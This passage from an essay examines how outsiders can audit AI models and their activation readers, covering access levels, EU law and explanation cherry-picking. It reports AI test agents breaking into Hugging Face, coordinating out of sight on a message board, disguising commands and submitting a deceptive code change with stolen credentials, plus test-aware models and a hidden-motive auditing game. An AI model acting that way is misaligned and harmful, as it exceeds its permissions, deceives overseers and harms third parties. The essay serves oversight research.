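A survey of about 200 machine-learning professionals found similar confusion. Many were willing to base deployment decisions on the charts while admitting that they did not understand the mathematics. Kaur was particularly surprised that people made up stories to explain oddities in what they saw.

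The study had only eleven participants and used charts rather than written explanations. But there is reason to expect people to do worse with written explanations. Users have to invent their own reason for a strange chart, whereas a written explanation already gives them one, such as that the model "is trying to satisfy a grader".

The same article describes an early system that produced fluent reasons without looking inside a model. Upol Ehsan and Mark Riedl recorded people talking aloud while they played the video game Frogger, then trained a network to turn a game-playing program's moves into similar remarks, such as "I'm moving left to stay behind the blue truck". The remarks reflect what a person might have been thinking when making the same move. Ehsan argues that reasons like these are useful because they prompt reflection, whether or not people understand them. That may be true for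 someone learning about a game, but an auditor would be mistaken to treat the remarks as a report on the program's calculations.

People can also trust a tool too little. Schmidt and Blatt cite Steyvers and Kumar (2024), who argue that users form incomplete or distorted ideas of how an AI system works. This helps explain why some people accept whatever a system tells them and others reject good advice from it. Warning everyone that readers make things up could therefore lead some auditors to dismiss useful leads.

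Replacing the human auditor with a language model does not remove the problem, since reader outputs sometimes misled Claude Opus 4.8 in tests by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues. A developer could repeat the manipulated-chart experiment with human or model auditors by giving them some explanations from a different transcript. If the auditors were just as confident in those, their confidence in the real explanations would be weak evidence that the explanations are accurate.

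## Who can run a reader and who cannot

An auditor could test a reader by planting secrets in a copy of the loan model, or by counting how often two readers raise the same false alarm. Both tests require access that usually only the developer has, so everyone else depends on what the developer shares.

### Five kinds of access

| What the developer shares | What someone can do with it | In the loan example |
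|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Change the input and compare the results | See whether the refusal becomes an approval without the late payments |
| Output probabilities | Measure effects too small to change the result | See whether the refusal becomes less certain |
| Activations | Run an existing reader or fit a probe | Look for the applicant's nationality in the model's state |
| Weights | Train a new reader, alter activations, or train the model further | Change what an activation holds about late payments and see whether the decision changes |
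| Training data | Search for the source of a behaviour | Find past decisions that taught the model to penalise late payments |

Output probabilities matter because a decision alone doesn't show how close it was. Suppose the loan model gives refusal a probability of 98 percent, which falls to 60 percent after the auditor deletes the late payments. If the system always picks the more likely answer, it refuses both versions. An auditor who sees only decisions would conclude that the late payments made no difference, although deleting them brought the application close to approval.

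An auditor with only a file of activations can find out what they contain, but she can't test whether any of it affects the model's decision, because that requires altering an activation while the model is running. She also needs a reader. She could train one from a different model using the activations alone, but a reader from another model family may hardly be able to interpret them. Training a good reader usually requires a copy of the target model's weights.

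With the weights, she can do nearly everything the developer can. She can also train the loan model further. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) recommends this technique for finding abilities that a developer has suppressed but not removed. Training on a few new examples can be enough to bring them back.

An auditor can have access to a model's training data without having access to its weights. Casper and colleagues group training data with source code, documentation and the results of internal tests as "outside-the-box" access. For some questions, the most useful kind of access is to the training data. When Claude answered English messages in Russian, Anthropic's researchers confirmed the cause by finding the faulty examples in the data, which they could not have done from the weights alone.

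### How much outputs can show

Researchers disagree about how much access to a model an audit needs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum, because querying a model is easy to repeat, works the same way whatever the model's design, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. It adds that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice.

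Black-box tests can't guarantee how a model will behave in real use. A model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it, and Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Still, these tests measure what the model does, which is what the applicant cares about, and the auditor doesn't have to trust a reader to interpret the result.

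Casper and colleagues reply that black-box tests can prove a fault exists by producing an example, but can't prove there is none, because nobody can try every input. They illustrate this with sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users. An auditor checking whether a chatbot answers conservatives and liberals differently could try thousands of conversations, find no difference, and still have missed the ones where it does. But if no classifier could tell from the model's internal state whether a user was conservative or liberal, the model could hardly be adjusting its answers to suit the user's politics.

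This reasoning is sound, but auditors will rarely get such a clean result. If the application states the applicant's nationality, the loan model will almost certainly represent it somewhere. A probe would then find it, but the auditor still wouldn't know whether it affected the refusal. Even if a linear probe found nothing, the model could be storing nationality in a form the probe can't detect.

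Casper and colleagues wrote before activation oracles and NLAs existed, but these newer tools haven't yet added much to the case for white-box access, at least for explaining single decisions. In tests by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, readers did not help a strong language model predict the effect of editing a prompt, and anyone with black-box access can make the edit and see the effect. The case is stronger for finding faults that appear only in situations an auditor wouldn't think to try. If a reader's output mentions a grader when nobody has mentioned grading, the auditor has a lead that thousands of ordinary queries might not have given her.

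The auditor of the loan model should start with outputs and probabilities, which are enough to detect many kinds of discrimination. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* calls black-box access a minimum and asks when auditors need more. Casper and colleagues recommend that audit reports state what access the auditors had, because a weak audit can give the public false confidence in a system. Three of Casper's co-authors worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, so they had a professional interest in better access, but the recommendation is good regardless.

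### What Anthropic released

When Anthropic announced NLAs in May 2026, it published the training code and finished NLAs for several open models, including Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. Anyone can try the NLAs on Neuronpedia, an interpretability website. A researcher can also download Gemma's weights, run the model on any text, and use the released NLA to describe its activations.

Outsiders can't run a reader on Claude. The release contained no reader for it, and a customer who obtained one would have no activations to run it on, because Claude's public interface returns only text. Even a behavioural experiment can be hard to repeat through that interface, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found with their odd-number experiment.

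The release has still made the method much easier to criticise. Dingeto, Denamganaï, Hu and Greenblatt, and Lek and colleagues tested existing NLAs for open models, and much of the evidence that NLAs invent details comes from their work. But the NLAs that outsiders can study differ from the ones Anthropic uses in its audits. For the released NLAs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave activations from chats half the weight during reinforcement learning. For the Claude NLAs, about 95 percent of the training text resembled ordinary web text, and the rest came from transcripts of earlier Claude models. Claude's NLAs may therefore read conversations better or worse than Gemma's, and only Anthropic can measure the difference.

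Cost is a smaller obstacle, at least for open models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for the Gemma-3-27B NLA took a day and a half on two machines with eight H100 chips each, and raised the fraction of variance explained from 0.38 to 0.71. If renting a chip costs $3 an hour, those 576 chip-hours cost about $1,700. This leaves out the warm start, failed attempts and engineers' time, but many university groups could afford it. The researchers warn that training may be prohibitively expensive for the largest commercial models.

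Running an NLA also takes a lot of computation, because it generates about 500 tokens for each activation. Reading every token of a 1,000-token loan application at a single layer would produce about 500,000 tokens of explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider reading every token impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens. For longer texts, someone has to choose which tokens to read, and an auditor who receives only the chosen explanations can't tell what the NLA would have generated for the others.

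If the developer built the loan model on Gemma, the auditor could use the public NLA for Gemma instead of borrowing the developer's, since NLAs can often read fine-tuned copies of the model they were trained to read. She would still need the loan model's activations from the developer.

### What each party has to take on trust

| Party | Can check | Has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's behaviour, and how well the reader finds planted secrets | The reader's claims about motives and beliefs |
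| Auditor with outputs only | Whether editing the application changes the decision | Everything the reader says about the model's internals |
| Auditor with activations and a borrowed reader | Whether another run, or a probe, gives the same result | That the activations come from the deployed model, and that the developer trained the reader properly |
| Auditor with weights and training data | The activations, by running the application again, and the reader, by training another | That the weights belong to the model that refused the loan, and that the data is complete |
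| Regulator with documents only | Whether the documents are consistent | That the developer's and auditor's accounts are accurate |
| Applicant | The facts about her own finances | Everything about the model |

An auditor with a full copy of the weights still has to trust that it is the right copy. The developer might send her last year's version by mistake, or a version it has already corrected. She can check this without special tools by submitting a few hundred new applications to the live service and running the same ones on her copy. If the decisions differ more than chance would explain, she has the wrong model or is running it differently. If they match, she has good evidence that the copy is right, though two versions could agree on ordinary applications and differ on unusual ones. Cryptographic proofs may eventually make this check more certain.

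The auditor who has only activations can't run the applications through the model herself, so she can't tell whether the activations came from this refusal, from an older model or from a different application. She could ask for activations from applications she has written, including some with unusual details. If a probe or reader detects those details in the right files, the developer probably ran the applications she sent, but she still wouldn't know whether it ran them on the deployed model.

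The applicant may have a legal right to an explanation, but she couldn't check it herself. To protect her, the regulator can name someone else to run the checks and require the developer to allow them.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes what the investigators were able to do. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits.

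The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. OpenAI gave the investigators those messages, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited written reasoning. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. Neither of the two main datasets contained activations.

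Ordinary customers can ask a model new questions, though they don't get its unedited reasoning or interviews with staff. METR could not ask new questions of the unreleased model behind about 95 percent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. So the investigators could study what the agents had written, but could not change the circumstances to see whether the main model would behave the same way again.

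The investigators found ways to check what they received. To estimate how much was missing, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board, though many of the transcripts were missing small parts. The transcripts did not show when individual actions happened, so the investigators estimated the times and tested their method against 20 exact times. The test was only partly independent because OpenAI supplied those exact times.

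The investigators had to take OpenAI's word for other facts, including that the transcripts were unredacted, though they saw no evidence otherwise. They also had to consider tampering by the agents, some of which had learned to disguise the commands they ran. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained disguised commands, all in small and obvious trials. METR found no case of an agent altering its records afterward, but could not rule it out.

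How OpenAI selected the data also mattered. The investigators began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen this way would probably exaggerate how many agents joined the attack. After the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board, whether or not they attacked anything, and the investigators substantially revised their report. An auditor who received NLA explanations only for suspicious tokens would have a similar problem.

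The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model. OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of free use. Copies of the same model made up about 5 percent of the agents in the incident. In its analysis, Sol sometimes accepted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and Sol's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR could not rule out that Sol had deliberately misled them.

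The investigators' position was much like that of someone relying on a reader, because they needed one opaque model to explain another, and the company under investigation had supplied both. They had one important advantage over someone reading an NLA's text. The transcripts were in words, so a person could check any particular summary against the original. They couldn't check every summary, and they expected that some errors remained.

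METR concluded that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, not to steal answers. That conclusion draws on what the agents wrote to themselves and each other. A reader might have found motives the agents didn't write down, but someone would have had to train one for the unreleased model and save or regenerate its activations. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and reading every token of a two-million-token transcript would produce about a billion tokens of explanation. Reading 50 tokens in each of the 1,300 transcripts would produce about 33 million, but would leave nearly all of the text unread.

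The agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions about the incident and excluded how the behaviour arose in training. In a July 28 post, just before the investigation began, METR had set out the questions a thorough external investigation should answer and the access it might need. According to The Decoder, the questions included whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would address the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months. Without the training records, outsiders can't trace the behaviour of OpenAI's agents back to training, as Anthropic did with Claude's Russian replies.

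OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators had to paraphrase others. They state that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They stand by their findings, but admit that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. This is a good reason not to leave access to the company's discretion.

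### What governments can require

Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request documents and information from companies that provide general-purpose models, the large models that other companies build on. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, when the documents are not enough to judge compliance or when it is investigating a serious risk across the EU. For an evaluation, it can request access to the model through a software interface or other technical means, including access to source code.

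Under Article 91, a regulator could obtain a developer's NLA explanations and its record of false alarms, but only as documents. Article 92 could plausibly cover activations, because exporting them is a technical means of examining the model. But the article does not mention them, and a company could argue that querying the model is enough. Both powers apply to providers of general-purpose models, so they would be more useful for investigating the model behind a lending system than for resolving a dispute over one refused loan.

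In June 2026, Anthropic proposed rules for AI, mainly to the US federal government. The Decoder reports that the proposal includes third-party audits, disclosure rules, and a government agency with the power to block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risks. It would apply only to large developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A company that adapted a small open model for lending would probably be exempt.

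A law that requires an audit may not specify what the auditor can see, and Casper and colleagues found that calls for audits often don't either. New York City, for example, requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and an auditor can compare outcomes between groups without looking inside the model. While the EU was drafting the AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways, such as testing inputs and outputs, to check an AI system than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated and worry that black-box audits will become the standard simply because they came first. If lawmakers want auditors to run readers, the rules will have to give auditors access to activations and the right to choose the inputs and layers.

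### Theft, secrets and privacy

A developer has good reasons not to hand over its weights, because access that helps an auditor find faults also helps an attacker. Anyone with a copy can run the model, remove its safeguards or study it for weaknesses, and the developer cannot get the copy back. Casper and colleagues themselves report that researchers produced some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on open models, whose weights they had, and then reusing them.

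Outside auditors can also be hacked. In March 2026, a METR researcher ran an app with a flaw that silently disabled its login check, and attackers stole a key to METR's account for public AI models (METR, 2026). In a second incident, attackers probed METR's public systems. METR believes that nobody reached sensitive data either time, though attackers could in principle have seen some sensitive model outputs. An auditor that held several companies' weights would be a far more attractive target.

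Each extra copy of the weights creates another opportunity for theft. Auditors wouldn't be the only risk, though, because developers are not perfectly secure either. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also broke into parts of OpenAI's infrastructure. Casper and colleagues reasonably argue that developers' employees may be more likely than auditors to pass on secrets, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

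Sharing activations is safer than sharing weights, but activations can reveal weights indirectly. Suppose one unit in a network multiplies two incoming numbers by secret weights and adds the results. An auditor sees it turn (1, 2) into 8 and (2, 1) into 7. The weights must therefore satisfy

*w₁* + 2*w₂* = 8 and 2*w₁* + *w₂* = 7,

so they are 2 and 3. Real networks include further steps that make this harder, but Casper and colleagues warn that some combinations of weights and activations may allow someone to reconstruct the model. Sharing a small subset of the weights, on the other hand, is unlikely to be a serious risk.

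A developer can reduce the danger by sharing activations from only one layer, but this also limits what an auditor can find. In the auditing game with Claude Haiku 3.5, for example, NLAs for a higher layer did not reveal the hidden motive. A developer that picks the layer could unintentionally hide a fault from the auditor.

Privacy is a problem even if the developer removes the text of the loan applications and shares only the activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained a model that accurately recovered prompts from their activations, so a file of these activations is close to a copy of the applications. The auditor could avoid the problem by using invented applicants to test for discrimination. But to explain a real refusal, she would need the applicant's permission and the same safeguards the lender uses for its own records.

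The auditor in a supervised audit doesn't have to publish everything she finds, so lenders would have a weak case if they also objected that applicants would learn to game the model. And a lender ought to want to know if a meaningless phrase could turn a refusal into an approval.

### Testing a model without taking a copy

An auditor can use a model's weights without having a copy of them. She runs her analysis on the developer's servers, and the software prevents her from copying the weights. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. This access allows every white-box technique they list except copying the model. OpenAI already offered a narrow version when it let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through an API.

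In a related arrangement, the auditor experiments on a mock version of the model, then submits her tests for the developer to run on the real one. Anthropic's release would suit this well. She could develop an investigation on Gemma, with the weights and NLA on her own machines, then send the code to Anthropic to run on Claude with Claude's NLA. She would probably need several rounds to adjust for differences between the models, especially in which layer to read.

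Auditors who need more freedom can work at the developer's offices, on computers that they can't connect to anything else. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspection, where the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. They also recommend confidentiality terms and conflict-of-interest rules like those for financial auditors. The Hugging Face investigation showed that on-site access isn't enough. The agreement also has to specify which models and data the auditor can use and who has the final say if the developer refuses a request.

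Casper and colleagues wrote in 2024 that designing a remote-access interface that is comprehensive, flexible and secure was an open research problem. Letting the auditor run any code she likes gives her more ways to extract the weights, but limiting her to a fixed menu of tests lets the developer decide what she can discover.

A fairly limited interface would be enough to audit the refused loan. The auditor needs to submit applications, choose which layer and tokens to read, run a reader, alter the activation, and see the reader's text and the model's new probabilities. She could then test whether changing the information about late payments makes the model less likely to refuse, without having the weights or a file of activations. She could check that the interface runs the deployed model by comparing its decisions with those of the live service. She should also be able to use her own reader,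 because otherwise the developer would choose the tool that explains its own model.

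## Explanations supplied by an interested party

An engineer who runs a reader on her own company's model usually wants to find out what is wrong with it. If the reader's text misleads her, she loses some time. When the company sends the same text to an applicant it has refused, it has reason to prefer some explanations to others, because the applicant may use them to challenge the decision. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) calls the engineer's situation cooperative and the applicant's adversarial. Post-hoc explanations are those that a separate tool, such as LIME, SHAP or a reader, produces after a black box has made its decision.

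Debugging and scientific research can be cooperative, as can a company's work on a skin-cancer detector with the doctors who use it. In these settings, having several explanations of one decision helps because each gives people something else to check. In a dispute, having several explanations lets the provider pick the one that suits it. Interests can diverge even within a company, for instance between a team auditing a model and colleagues who want to release it on time.

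### Two true explanations of one refusal

Bordt and colleagues' argument has three premises:

1. Many different explanations fit a single decision.
2. No agreed fact about the model makes one of them the correct explanation.
3. The provider chooses which one to give, and in a dispute it gains by giving one that the recipient can't use against it.

If the premises are true, an applicant can't count on the explanation to reveal grounds for a challenge, even if every word of it is accurate.

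Suppose a lender gives each applicant one point per €1,000 of annual income, plus 12 points for living outside a postal district called Eastside, and approves anyone with at least 50 points. An applicant who earns €40,000 and lives in Eastside gets 40 points, so the lender refuses her. It could truthfully write either that she would have got the loan if she had earned €10,000 more, or that she would have got it if she had lived outside Eastside, which would have given her 52 points. The explanation about income gives her a target, while the one about her district may help her prove discrimination, since postal districts can stand in for ethnicity. A lender worried about a lawsuit would send the one about income.

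The lender has a similar choice if it uses SHAP, which divides the gap between her score and an average score among the features. Suppose the average income is €46,000 both in Eastside and overall, and three-quarters of all applicants live outside Eastside.

| Whose average the lender uses | Her score compared with the average | Due to income | Due to district |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −15 | −6 | −9 |
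| Applicants from Eastside | −6 | −6 | 0 |

When a lender explains its model's decision about a loan applicant, her district may get more weight than her income if the lender compares her with all applicants, but no weight if it compares her only with her neighbours. The lender could defend the second choice as comparing like with like. Bordt and colleagues found the same effect in a small artificial dataset they built with two groups of people, where changing the comparison group moved almost all the importance from one feature to the other.

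With real models, a provider has many more choices. On a standard dataset of German loan applicants with 20 features each, Bordt and colleagues found over 100 changes per person that would have reversed the decision. The explanation also depends on which model the provider chooses. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) were about equally accurate and agreed on 94 percent of cases, yet their SHAP explanations could differ considerably even for a patient on whom they agreed. A provider can also deliberately make explanation tools produce misleading results, but the argument doesn't depend on that, because an honest developer might make any of the choices above.

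The second premise is the easiest to overstate. Bordt and colleagues write that for a complicated black box, even an expert who examined the whole model could not find a unique true reason for a decision. In the Eastside example, there is no single reason even though the whole formula is known, because the refusal depends on both income and district. But some explanations are false. The formula doesn't use the applicant's age, so the lender can't truthfully say that it refused her because of her age. And some questions have only one answer, such as whether the formula would have approved her if only her district had been different. There is no agreement on which question to ask, but a regulator could settle that.

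Bordt and colleagues similarly advise that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the provider's explanations and run her own tests on the model's decisions. So their argument is strong against letting the provider choose the question, but much weaker against explanations that answer a question someone else has set.

### How often explanation methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who used tools like LIME and SHAP at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee recalled a loan refusal where one explanation showed the applicant's bankruptcy as a reason for refusal and another showed it as a reason against.

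The researchers then measured disagreement among six methods, which make 15 possible pairs. Their simplest measure is the share of top features that two explanations have in common. If two lists of the five most important features share three, the score is 0.6. Stricter measures also require the shared features to have the same rank, or to push the decision in the same direction.

One test used a neural network that rated criminal defendants' risk of reoffending from seven features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods, the two methods' rankings of the features were negatively correlated for some defendants, meaning that one method tended to rank high the features that the other ranked low. Disagreement was generally stronger on the German loan data. On news articles, where every word is a feature, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On photographs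 divided into regions, however, LIME and a version of SHAP ranked the regions in nearly the same order.

Two explanations can disagree without either being false, because explanation methods measure different things. Nearly all the data scientists in the interviews said that importance values from different methods were not directly comparable. A provider that can choose among several defensible explanations therefore doesn't need a false one to serve its interests.

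Professionals have no settled way of choosing between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of them to people who worked with explanation tools and asked which they would rely on. In 86 percent of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. If specialists with nothing at stake choose arbitrarily, it will be hard to show that a lender did anything wrong by choosing the explanation that favoured it.

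Requiring the methods to agree wouldn't solve this. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes that developers control the amount of disagreement during training. The resulting model may be easier to work with, but an applicant could no longer treat agreement between two explanations as evidence that the explanations are right, because the developer would have trained the model to make them agree.

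### What the provider of a reader chooses

Bordt and colleagues wrote about tabular data and tools like SHAP, so their argument needs some adjustment for tools that read activations. The second premise is weaker for many individual claims, because whether an activation contains information about two late payments is a factual question, even if it is hard to answer. But there is no agreed fact about which activation explains a refusal. A model with 80 layers produces 80,000 activations for a 1,000-token application, and a verbalizer can write a different text each time it reads the same activation.

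This gives the developer a lot of freedom even if it never edits a word. Suppose that 90 percent of an NLA's explanations of one activation mention the applicant's nationality. If the developer generates 20 explanations independently, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one won't mention it. The developer could send her that one, and it would be a genuine output of the NLA.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe many of the choices they made at Anthropic. There is no sign that they made these choices to mislead anyone, but the list shows how much an outsider would need to know.

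| Choice | What the researchers report | What an outsider would need to check its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | In the auditing game, an NLA for one layer mentioned the reward model, and one for a higher layer never did | Readers for several layers |
| Tokens | They read 50 random tokens per transcript to measure awareness of tests | Explanations of the other tokens |
| Samples | They averaged the changes from five explanations in the experiment on rewards | Repeated runs on the same activation |
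| Length of training | Mentions of the reward model spiked about halfway through training, and they don't know why | Copies of the reader from other stages of training |
| Excerpts | They present their main examples as curated excerpts | The full explanations |
| Prompt | They withheld the system prompt in the case where Claude ignored a tool's answer | The original prompt |

Claude didn't mention the tool's wrong answer, possibly because it treated the output as confidential. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the system prompt described the tool's outputs as hidden from the user for security reasons, but also instructed Claude to report results accurately. The prompt's exact wording was withheld, so outsiders can't judge how likely this explanation is.

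Someone who has only the published text can't detect most of these choices. A reader may recognise an excerpt but can't tell from it what the company left out. For the open models, anyone can run the released NLAs again on the same activation or on other tokens, though checking another layer would require training another NLA. For Claude, outsiders know about the choices in the table only because the researchers disclosed them. A lender that expected a lawsuit would have less reason to disclose such choices.

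### Testimony and exoneration

People can misinterpret an explanation tool's output by treating it as if it came from the explained model itself, or by concluding that the model has no problems because the output doesn't mention any.

Šekrst and Geld explain the mistake about testimony with the everyday remark "Cilantro tastes like soap to me." Nobody else can check this, but people accept it because speakers are generally reliable about how things taste to them. Speakers are less reliable about causes, such as whether the taste was why they left the restaurant early. A verbalizer has no comparable record of reliability on either kind of claim. It is also separate from the model it describes, even if it started as a copy. When an NLA described Anthropic's blackmail test as a scenario "designed to manipulate me", the "me" came from the verbalizer. Šekrst and Geld describe such text as an outsider's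 interpretation written in the first person.

The mistake about silence is probably more useful to a company under investigation, because the company can produce silence by checking only a few places. Suppose a model's response has 5,000 tokens, and evidence of a hidden motive is readable at 50 of them. A reader that runs on 50 random tokens, and never misses evidence at a token it reads, has about a 60 percent chance of finding nothing. To bring that chance below 5 percent, the company would have to run it on about 300 tokens. Real readers also miss evidence at the tokens they do read, as Anthropic's NLA did in the blackmail test.

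Careful researchers can also treat what an explanation omits as evidence. The NLA's text didn't mention deception until Claude gave its own answer, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded from this that Claude hadn't planned to deceive anyone about the tool's answer. They may well be right, but that conclusion is also the more comfortable one for the company that built the model, so it needs as much outside support as an accusation of deception would.

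### Anthropic's announcement and the technical paper

Šekrst and Geld blame part of the confusion on how Anthropic presented NLAs to the public. They call the technical paper careful and the announcement less so, and point out that people outside the field mostly read announcements. Anthropic subtitled the announcement "Turning Claude's thoughts into text" and wrote that activations encode Claude's thoughts and that, unlike earlier tools, this method "does speak for itself—literally". Šekrst and Geld report that the news sites GIGAZINE and 36Kr then described NLAs as putting AI models' thoughts into words, or as revealing their actual thoughts.

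The treatment of numbers supports their criticism better than the vocabulary does. Anthropic wrote in the announcement that NLAs indicate Claude "is aware it is being evaluated" on 26 percent of SWE-bench Verified problems. But in the technical paper, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a score of 20 percent would not mean the model believed it was in a test 20 percent of the time, and that their rule for counting a transcript as aware is arbitrary.

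The announcement also compares the 26 percent with a rate of under 1 percent in ordinary Claude.ai conversations. It leaves out the 4 percent noise floor from Claude Code transcripts, which is arguably the closer comparison for a programming benchmark. Its main example of unspoken suspicion is the blackmail test, but it doesn't mention that the NLA measure on this test was lower than the rate at which Claude openly voiced suspicion. An announcement has to leave most things out, but these omissions all make the result look cleaner.

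Still, Šekrst and Geld draw the contrast too sharply. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write in their abstract that Claude "believed, but did not say" that it was being tested, and elsewhere that an NLA captures the model's "latent belief". Their evidence doesn't support claims this strong. Anthropic, meanwhile, included caveats in its announcement. It said the method's most important limitation is that its explanations can be wrong, and that false claims about a model's reasoning are harder to catch than false claims about a text. It also wrote that its researchers read explanations for themes and try to confirm findings by other methods, and that it interprets the auditing game cautiously. These caveats would have properly warned a regulator who read to the end, but most of them come near the end, after several examples of what Claude was supposedly thinking, and the news coverage that Šekrst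 and Geld cite repeated the language of thoughts.

### What the applicant can demand

In 2022, Bordt and colleagues wrote that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, contained no general right to an explanation, and that the Court of Justice of the European Union would have to settle how much explanation the law required. The Court settled much of that question on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. The case arose after a mobile phone company in Austria refused someone a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

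The Court ruled that a person in this position has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so a complicated formula isn't enough. The Court suggested that a company could meet this requirement by telling people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

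If the applicant lives in the EU and the lender's decision was fully automated, this ruling should help her. It points towards a checkable claim about what the model would have decided with different data. A reader's text seems a poor substitute, because an untested account of one activation hardly establishes what the lender "actually" did. However, the lender still has some choice over which changes to describe. In the Eastside example, it could describe the effect of a higher income and never mention the postal district, so the applicant would do better to ask about specific changes herself.

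The Court also ruled that a company can't refuse to explain simply because it considers the information a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much she may see. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets either. At least the lender doesn't make the decision, but the authority or court would still need expert help to judge whether a reader's text was true.

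Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a more specific right to people significantly affected by decisions based on high-risk AI systems, which include most credit-scoring systems. They can ask the organisation that used the system, here the lender, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A lender that bought its model from another company may have neither the model's activations nor a tool to interpret them, and would then have to pass on whatever the developer supplied.

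Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by the National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amending law has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter from most of those duties, so the applicant could argue that it already applies. A lender could reply that a right concerning high-risk systems cannot apply before the rules on those systems do. Until December 2027, she should not count on Article 86, and the GDPR is the safer basis for a request.

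### Limiting the provider's choices

One remedy is for the developer to commit to a procedure before it sees any results. It could publish the layer, the tokens, the number of samples and the version of the reader it will use, and promise to release every explanation in full. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did something similar with their marking scheme for the auditing game. Once its grades matched their own, they stopped changing it and applied it to every run.

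This would stop a developer from generating 20 explanations and publishing the most convenient one, but not from choosing a layer that it has found rarely produces embarrassing explanations. The auditor or regulator should therefore help set the procedure. Even if the developer follows it exactly, the NLA's explanation can still include two late payments that never happened.

Outsiders could also build the tool that explains the model. The developer then couldn't choose a version that happened to favor its model, but the outsiders would need access to the model, and their tool might make the same mistakes as the developer's. Outsiders also have interests. An auditor may want the developer to hire it again, and a campaign group may want a scandal. A good arrangement would let both sides run a tool and publish all the results, which would expose many one-sided choices. But if the two tools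 disagreed, nobody could tell from their explanations alone which was right.

Publishing an explanation tool's failures would help people judge how much to expect from it. Suppose a company investigates 40 strange behaviours, and its tool points to the right cause in four. If the company publishes only those four cases, the tool will look far more reliable than it is. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a fair number of failures, but not the total number of investigations behind their case studies, so people can't calculate a success rate from the paper.

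Šekrst and Geld propose that every explanation come with the reader's error rate on claims that people can check. They would also print claims about what an activation contains separately from claims about what it does, and label the second kind as hypotheses until someone tests them by intervention. This is an easy change that would have improved the applicant's letter. "The application contains two late payments" and "the late payments led to the refusal" would appear under separate headings, the second marked as untested. But an error rate describes many explanations together, so she still couldn't tell from it whether the sentence about her is wrong.

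### Proving where an explanation came from

Cryptography can guarantee that a company followed a stated procedure without making it reveal its model. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system for LIME, using the example of a bank that refuses loans.

The bank first publishes a commitment, a short string calculated from the model's weights. The string doesn't reveal the weights, but the bank can't later produce different weights that match it. When a customer applies, the bank sends her its decision, a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which lets her verify a statement about secret data without seeing the data. If the proof passes, she knows that the bank computed the explanation correctly from the committed model. This prevents the bank from using one model for decisions and a fairer-looking one for explanations.

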